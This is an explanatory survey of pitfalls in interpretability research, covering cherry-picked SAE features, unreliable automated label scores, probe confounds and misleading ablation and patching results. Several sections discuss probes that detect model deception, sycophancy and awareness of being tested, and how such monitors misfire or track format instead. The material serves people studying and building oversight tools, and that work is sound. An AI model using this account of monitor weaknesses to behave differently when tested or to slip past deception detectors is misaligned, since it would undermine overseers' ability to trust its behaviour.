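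One known cause is feature absorption. SAE training penalises using many features at once, so a general "maths" feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra if a more specific "algebra" feature is active. The top examples for "maths" would still look coherent, so a researcher who used the feature to find all the mathematical text in a dataset would miss the algebra without realising it.

### Five features out of 16,000

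Readers also need to know how researchers chose the features they show. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, none of which has a clear meaning. If 1% of them have top examples that look coherent by chance, the researchers have 160 coherent-looking features and can show the best five.

All five examples may be striking, and the researchers may have reported every passage accurately. But an SAE in which 80% of the features were coherent would also supply five excellent examples. The figure was almost certain to look good in either case, so it barely helps us tell which one is true.

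A random sample is much more informative. If the researchers pick 50 features at random from each SAE before looking at any, they should find about 40 coherent ones in the good SAE and, on average, 0.5 in the bad one. The chance of finding five or more in the bad SAE is less than 1 in 5,000. The sample doesn't need to be large, but the paper has to show or count every feature in it, including the dull ones.

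The same applies to the passages shown for each feature. A few drawn at random from each part of the activation range would show whether the theme holds at weaker activations, and a few near misses would show where it stops.

### Scoring a label on unseen text

Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers have language models write the labels and other language models score them. A good label should let someone who has never seen the feature predict when it will activate on new text. Paulo and colleagues describe three common tests:

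- In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, the scorer reads the label and a passage and says whether the feature activates anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Even a simple score can mislead. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the share of unseen passages on which the scorer correctly predicts whether the feature activates. If 10 of 100 passages activate the feature, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 90%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, gives the same scorer 50%. *Beyond Redundancy* describes a test in which every passage activates the feature, so a judge that always answered "yes"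 would get full marks.

Adding random passages doesn't solve everything. OpenAI's published scores used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $p$ of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

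$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance is about 0.05%. So the label will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it claims is false. It would predict the neuron's activity very well on ordinary text, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model represents about the year 2001.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 ways of scoring labels in cases where the right label was known. Correlation on a mixture of top and random passages ranked 15th for both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Ordinary correlation ranked first for both, so the problem seems to be the choice of passages more than the formula.

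### How reliable are the scores?

The language models used for scoring seem to judge passages much as people do. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time. When the larger GPT-5 repeated the scoring, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE training method.

This doesn't show that the score would be the same with other passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested that directly. They scored SAE features from two language models several times, changing one thing at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

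$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score when the conditions change. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero.) The values for Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models, were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
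|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Changing the text collection may change a score for a good reason, since a feature for computer code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. Drawing different passages from the same collection should make no difference, but for simulation and detection it removed nearly all the agreement. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. So a researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study may be choosing almost at random.

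Average scores were much steadier. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the differences between SAE designs were also small, and which design scored higher depended on the test, so a small gap between two papers' averages is weak evidence of which SAE is better.

The intraclass correlation can also be low because the features differ little in quality, which makes the numerator small. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model and one layer of each network, with at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values may differ in other settings. Their advice is easy to follow. They recommend scoring the same features on several random draws, reporting how well the results agree, and naming the text collection, the sampling method and the model that wrote the labels.

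Stable scores could still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features and their labels. The software had usually cut the activating passages so that the most active token fell exactly in the middle. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked and never reads the label or the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

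The website hadn't stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the language models. Chen found little sign that the language models used the shortcut, though only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. Chen also could not show that the shortcut changes which features rank highest. These caveats limit the finding, but it still means that a score of 0.84 on these tests isn't by itself evidence that the label is right.

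Chen's remedy is to report the best score that a rule can get without the label, and to repeat the test with the labels shuffled between features. On passages cut at random places, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, got a correlation of 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the labels did carry real information about the features, although a correlation of 0.194 leaves most of their behaviour unexplained. (Even a label that predicts a feature well may say little about what the network learned, since, as Chen notes, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights also score well.)

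### What a single case is good for

Single cases are still useful, although an explanation that fits one prompt may not fit others. Nanda thinks it is fine to spend the exploration stage on case studies, even on one prompt. His Othello neuron was one such case, and he tested the idea it gave him with probes that didn't depend on the neuron. To test a hypothesis, he wants numbers, or failing that, cases picked at random, because it is easy to cherry-pick without meaning to.

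He makes an exception for claims that something exists. To show that some SAE features belong to groups that represent a single property in several dimensions, a researcher needs only one convincing group and can legitimately search thousands of features to find it. The example still has to be sound. A feature known only from the passages that activate it most strongly would be weak evidence, since it may not represent what those passages suggest.

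Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, is much more critical of striking examples. In his 2023 essay series, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he argues that researchers too often look at a result, decide what it means and stop, treating a hypothesis as a conclusion. He also thinks that judging methods by their most attractive examples leads researchers to favour methods that do well in the best case and on mechanisms simple enough for a person to recognise. Safety work, in his view, needs methods that do well in the average or worst case.

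Some of Casper's examples come from image models. A well-known 2017 article on feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron, opened with pictures that are easy to describe. Casper set them beside pictures for arbitrary neurons in a deep layer of another network, which were much less clear, and said that in his experience the unclear ones were typical. The networks differed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. He also looked up all four papers at NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference, with "interpretability" in their titles, and judged that none had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. These papers illustrate his complaint, but four are too few to show how common the problem is.

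Casper accepts that illustrative examples help readers and that exploratory work is valuable, so he and Nanda agree on more than their tone suggests. They differ on how much evidence is enough. Suppose a neuron's visualisation looks like a dog, and dog photographs do activate it. Most of the remedies above would add random photographs, photographs that activate the neuron weakly, and dog photographs that don't activate it. Casper would still want the researcher to ablate the neuron and do something useful with the interpretation. That is reasonable if the researcher claims that the network uses the neuron to recognise dogs, but too much to ask if the claim is only that the neuron responds to them.

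## When is information found inside a model not used by it?

Casper would want an ablation before anyone claims that a network uses its "dog" neuron to recognise dogs. Probes need the same caution. When a probe predicts a property accurately, it is tempting to conclude that the network works with that property, but the accuracy could have another cause:

- The probe works out the property itself from simpler information in the activations.
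- The activations contain the property, but the model doesn't use it for the behaviour in question.
- The probe has learned something else that goes with the property in the researcher's data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) says that measurement and claim are mismatched when researchers present a probe's ability to read a concept from a network as evidence that the network computes that concept.

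### When the probe does the work

The non-linear probe in the Othello project probably computed the disc colours from simpler features. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes a more general argument that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, for instance by recognising each word and memorising its answer.

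Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task, which has the same possible answers as the real task but random labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small represents which words are people's names. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin once for every word in the vocabulary. "Mary" might get "yes", "John" "no" and "store" "yes", and each word keeps its label wherever it appears. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

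$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both reach 98% on the real task, but one gets 60% on the control task and the other gets 95%, so their selectivities are 38 and 3 points. The second probe could have reached 98% by memorising a list of names, so its score is poor evidence about GPT-2.

Hewitt and Liang's test used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 parts of speech. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

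Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because they can identify individual words more easily there.

Low selectivity means that the probe could have reached its accuracy even if the model lacked the property, but the model may still have it. Critics also doubt that a control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control label, so the control task may be trivially easy in a way that real language isn't. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74.48% on a control task. That made it the least selective probe in the study by that measure, although the paper's other tests had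 suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that nothing in the activations can help a probe predict random labels. Selectivity therefore seems more useful for choosing between probes on one task than as an absolute measure of what a model represents.

### When the model has no need of the property

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using past-tense and present-tense sentences. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same design had trained on an equal number of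 pairs not selected for tense. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already reflected how people use words in a large body of text. In networks that started from random vectors and trained on all the pairs, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance.

The rules used to select sentences by tense matched the probing benchmark's own labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in a random half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less information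 about it. The networks were older designs, not transformers, but the result still shows that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require.

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property from its activations and measure how its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT's final step could still predict words from the edited activations.

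The experiment included two controls because any edit may do damage. The first compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. The second gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the final step. If accuracy didn't recover, the edit had destroyed other information too.

Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions instead reduced it only to 89.7%, and restoring the part-of-speech labels raised it slightly above its original level. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. But removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before, so the final prediction step didn't depend on it.

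BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in these tests. When they hid the word, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. They report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance, but they tested only six properties, too few to settle the question.

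The results depended heavily on how the information was removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments and compares the original removal method with mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between the average activation for that category and the average for all the others. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each edit. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

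| Property removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, removing random directions hurt BERT's performance more than removing the property's directions in two of the three cases, so the drops in those cases are no evidence that BERT used the property. For grammatical relations, the method had removed 779 directions, while BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so little information could have survived whether the directions were random or not. Mean projection removed 41, and removing the property then hurt performance more than removing random directions in all three cases.

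The better methods support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but they suggest the effect is much smaller. In this repeat, the loss for broad parts of speech was 21 points with the original method, 7 with mean projection, and 4 with LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Some part-of-speech information may remain in a non-linear form, so the smaller figures could understate the effect.

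### Looking for knowledge and finding "Banana"

A model may know that a statement is false and still output it, for instance because the statement is a common misconception. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to find what a model knows without labelled answers. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises this loss for each question:

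$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to make both terms small.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Take the property "the question mentions an animal". For every question that does, let $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$. The loss is $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 + \min(1, 0)^2 = 0$. For every other question, let $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$, and the loss is again 0. So a low loss can't show that a probe has found knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe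 could represent the property.

Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler methods that also work without labels could separate positive reviews from negative ones. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). The simpler methods now mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

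Those words wouldn't appear in a real dataset, so later experiments used more natural distractions. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate here. Farquhar and colleagues also tried three reasonable wordings of a prompt about common misconceptions, with no planted distraction. With Chinchilla, accuracy changed noticeably with the wording. The differences were less systematic in other models.

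Probes trained on the correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained the correct answer. The methods without labels had instead picked out whatever was most prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues also noted that the data from their Alice experiment fit two explanations. Each text ended with a second judgement, "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probes may have tracked Alice's opinion, or they may have detected only whether the two judgements used the same word.

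### A test-awareness probe that followed the format

Even when its training labels are correct, a probe may detect some other property that correlates with them. For example, researchers who study test awareness want to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, because if it can, its behaviour in tests might not show how it behaves elsewhere. They have often trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real chat requests. But many benchmark questions follow a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, and chat requests rarely do, so these probes may be detecting layout instead of test awareness.

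In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) therefore varied format separately from purpose. A language model rewrote chat requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as informal tests. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and chat requests of similar length, and another on all four kinds of prompt. All the activations came from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each probe classified as tests.

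| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings, standing in for informal tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but it was wrong on nearly every chat request rewritten in the benchmark layout. Rewriting chat requests in a formal, academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so the layout seems to have caused the errors.

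Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real difference between tests and ordinary use, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as recovering a genuine signal. The evidence is weaker than these claims suggest, because the informal tests all came from one dialogue collection and the opening line of a conversation doesn't obviously look like a test. The second probe may have learned to recognise where each text came from, including which questions a language model had rewritten. A better check would use informal tests and rewritten requests from sources the probe had never seen.

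It is also hard to say how the probe should label a rewritten request, because the model has only the text to go on, and a question with four lettered options looks like a test. If the model inferred that it was probably being tested, a good test-awareness probe should respond. So the experiment shows that the usual probe can't separate format from purpose. It doesn't show that Llama is unaware of tests, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it does.

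### Telling the explanations apart

If two properties always occur together in the training data, more data of the same kind won't help separate them. Researchers need examples in which the properties vary independently, or pairs that differ in only one of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same task, style, length and topic, but one mentioned a test and the other presented the task as a user's request. This largely rules out format as an explanation for the probe's results, though the probe might still respond to words like "benchmark".

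Researchers who can't balance the data can design a control for the confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore also trained control probes with labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, so their predictions relied on more than position.

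The next check is to test the probe on a new kind of data, preferably chosen so that the suspected correlation no longer holds. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two published deception probes. They had a model give sarcastic answers, play a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, and recite or translate somebody else's lie. None of these replies was an attempt to mislead, yet the probes often classified them as deceptive. Ordinary test data might never have exposed this error, because replies that contain a falsehood in such data are usually also deceptive.

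A failure on new data doesn't mean that the activations lack the information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that a deception probe restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen directions nearly matched a probe trained on the new data itself. But the search for those directions used labels from the new data, so the result shows that useful directions exist, not that a researcher could have picked them in advance. (The paper also reports some success with a language model choosing them.)

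A text-only baseline takes less work than either check. The usual baseline counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that are common across all the texts, and trains a simple classifier on the weighted counts. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

Word counts come much closer to methods that use activations on some tasks than on others. Results are usually given as AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts reached 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions with Google's Gemma 3 12B, and probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes were 0.03 to 0.08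 better. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word counts alone reached 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. For sentiment they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method using activations, probably because counting words separately loses the meaning of phrases like "not bad".

The baseline needs to use the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed for a model's decision whether to intervene. Before the model had written out its reasoning, the probes were only modestly better than word counts from the prompt, so their accuracy wasn't good evidence that the model had already decided. After the reasoning, the probes were much better, so the activations now held information that the prompt alone didn't reveal. But the written reasoning might have revealed it just as well, and ruling that out would take a baseline that also uses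 the reasoning. Even a probe that beats word counts may be relying on a confound they miss, such as layout.

Even after these checks, showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind combining a probe with an ablation: the representation is in the neurons or directions the researcher removes, the removal is complete, and the change in behaviour comes from removing the concept and not from other damage. Elazar and colleagues' random-direction control addresses the third assumption, and the repeat of their experiments shows how important that control is.

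### When detection is enough

A researcher who wants to detect deceptive or dangerous messages may not need to know how the model produces them, so a probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe finds. Gupta and colleagues note that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for changing it, so failing to steer the model with a probe's direction is evidence against a causal claim about that direction, but not against using the probe as a detector. Ravichander and colleagues likewise think that probes can show what information is available to a later system that uses the activations.

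A detector has to work on the inputs it will receive, and it should beat alternatives that need less compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe for conversations with serious consequences did much better than a word-count classifier on new datasets. Combining a probe with another detector often worked better than either alone, which suggests that they caught different cases.

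Several narrow detectors may also work better than one general detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUC by 0.032 with a single deception probe and by 0.108 with probes matched to particular types of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance.

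False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. That might be acceptable if a second check that uses more resources follows, but not if the system blocks every reply the probe flags.

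A detector can even rely on a confound, as long as the confound still correlates with the behaviour wherever people use the detector. Devbunova's usual probe would work well for sorting standard benchmark questions from casual chat, but it would probably misclassify a multiple-choice homework question that a student pasted into a chat.

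## How can an intervention give the wrong answer?

An intervention shows how a network behaves after a particular change, which may not reveal what the changed part normally does. Suppose a researcher removes an attention head from GPT-2 small and the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". The head may not have contributed to that preference, or a later head may have compensated for its removal. If the preference disappears instead, the head may have carried information the model needed, or removing it may have given later layers an input unlike any in training.

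### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation can replace an activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a different input (resampling).

Suppose a head outputs 9 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and 11 when it comes second. Replacing the output with zero removes this information, but it also shifts the value by about 10, five times the difference between the two normal values. If a later component depends on the output being near 10, it may fail for reasons unrelated to names. Replacing the output with the average, 10, avoids this large shift, but no sentence produces that value, so it is hard to predict how later components will respond. Resampling gives 9 or 11, which are both normal, but the value may not fit the rest of the run. If a second head also encodes the position of the repeated name, the two outputs can now indicate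 different positions, which never happens on a real sentence.

Published projects have replaced activations with zeros, with averages, and with activations from a second input, which is called resampling. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers resampling, and cites an argument that zeros and averages both take a network too far from activations it could produce. Heimersheim and Nanda say more cautiously that resampling tends to stay closer to the network's normal activations. They also find it more precise. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, including the language of the text and the kind of word that should come next, while a well-chosen second input changes only one of these.

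### Restoring and corrupting find different parts

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why restoring a clean activation and corrupting one can give different answers. In both circuits, a component C reads two earlier components, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C is an AND gate in one circuit, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate in the other, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

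| Experiment | A and B afterwards | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Restore B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt A | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupt B | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the AND gate, restoring A or B alone leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter. Corrupting either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so this experiment finds both. With the OR gate it is the other way round. Restoring A or B is enough to bring back the output, but corrupting one has no effect because the other is still 1. (Patching C itself changes the output in every case.)

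A researcher who only restores activations can miss components that have to work together, and one who only corrupts them can miss components that can replace each other. The made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" network contained an AND gate. Nanda's Othello neuron looks more like one input to an OR gate, since restoring it had a large effect but the model could make the clean prediction without it.

Corrupting A and B together would reveal the OR gate, but it is hard to know which components to pair. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and a behaviour may have more than one backup.

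### The corrupted prompt and the measure

Zhang and Nanda repeated several published patching experiments to see how much the results depended on the researchers' choices. They corrupted prompts in two ways: they either replaced a key word or phrase with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum", or added large random noise to the vectors that represent the key words.

In the sentences about Mary and John, they corrupted the second "John" and then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads they found from the main groups in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Each heading ends with the measure used.

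| Heads and their role | Swapped name, probability | Noise, probability | Swapped name, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers copy the answer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Induction heads detect it in another way | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
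| Negative name movers lower the answer's score | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All five groups | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

With probability as the measure, swapping the name and adding noise each found six heads, but the two sets differed. All of these heads belonged to the known circuit, so the main problem was the circuit heads each method missed. Corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" instead of the second "John" allowed nearly every combination of methods to find all three name movers.

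The choice of measure can make an experiment miss an important head, as happened with one of the negative name movers. In the corrupted run with the swapped name, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that works against this answer could lower its probability by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as important, and this one lowered it by 0.022. Logit difference has no lower bound, and both negative heads were found when it was used instead.

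Noise seems to cause a different problem. In clean runs, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism that normally directs their attention to the right name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of 1.04 when Zhang and Nanda had swapped the name, but only 0.49 when they had added noise. They call this evidence tentative but recommend swapping words where possible.

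They also recommend the logit difference, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can rise because a patch has damaged the model. In the earlier invented case, the logit difference was 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. A patch that left the model with no preference between the names would raise it to 0, a recovery of 0.25, even though the patch restored nothing useful. Looking at the two names' scores separately helps to catch this. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since this takes little effort, and finding out why any of them disagree.

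The same choices affect where a model seems to store facts. Meng and colleagues argued that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers (the blocks of neurons) while it processes the last token of the subject. They used noise, measured probability and restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that each of these choices made the location look sharper. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects. With noise and probability, restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring them separately. With swapped subjects, the last subject token had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

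These results don't prove that Meng and colleagues had the wrong location. Layers may really work together, and noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, swapping words did. But when the location depends this much on the method, a single plot is weaker evidence than it appears.

### When later layers make up for the loss

OR gates matter in practice because Wang and colleagues found something like one in GPT-2 small. When they ablated a name mover, heads that had contributed little began to copy the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

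"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let every later layer respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

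To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. They replaced each activation with activations from 15 other prompts, because results varied widely from one replacement to another. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less than before. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

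That figure combines two processes with different meanings. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the final logit by only 0.6. This could happen in two ways:

- A backup layer adds 1.4 only when the first layer is missing. The contribution to the final logit falls from 2.0 to 1.4.
- A later layer always subtracts 70% of whatever the first layer adds. The contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.

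Both networks give the same ablation result, but only the first has a backup. In the second, most of what the layer adds never reaches the output, so 0.6 is a reasonable measure of the layer's effect. In Chinchilla, the balance between backup and reduced subtraction shifted with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers subtracting less, so it would be wrong to say that backup heads make up for 70% of the lost effect.

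Wang and colleagues suggested that backups develop because dropout switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues could only guess at other causes. They also studied whole layers in one model, so their results don't show how much individual heads compensate for each other or how common self-repair is outside factual prompts.

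Partial repair makes an important component harder to see but doesn't usually hide it completely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% of a large effect can still be large. The component is more likely to be missed when software ranks components by their total effect and discards the weakest. Measuring direct effects as well, or checking which later components change after an ablation, can reveal the problem. Path patching, which lets a changed activation reach only one chosen later component, can show whether the earlier component acts through the later one or the later one adjusts for the earlier one.

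### A direction that works only when patched

All of these experiments replaced whole components. Because networks often seem to represent features as directions, researchers also patch along a single direction, changing how far an activation extends along it and leaving the rest alone. If $h$ is the current activation, $h'$ is the activation from another input and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

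$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

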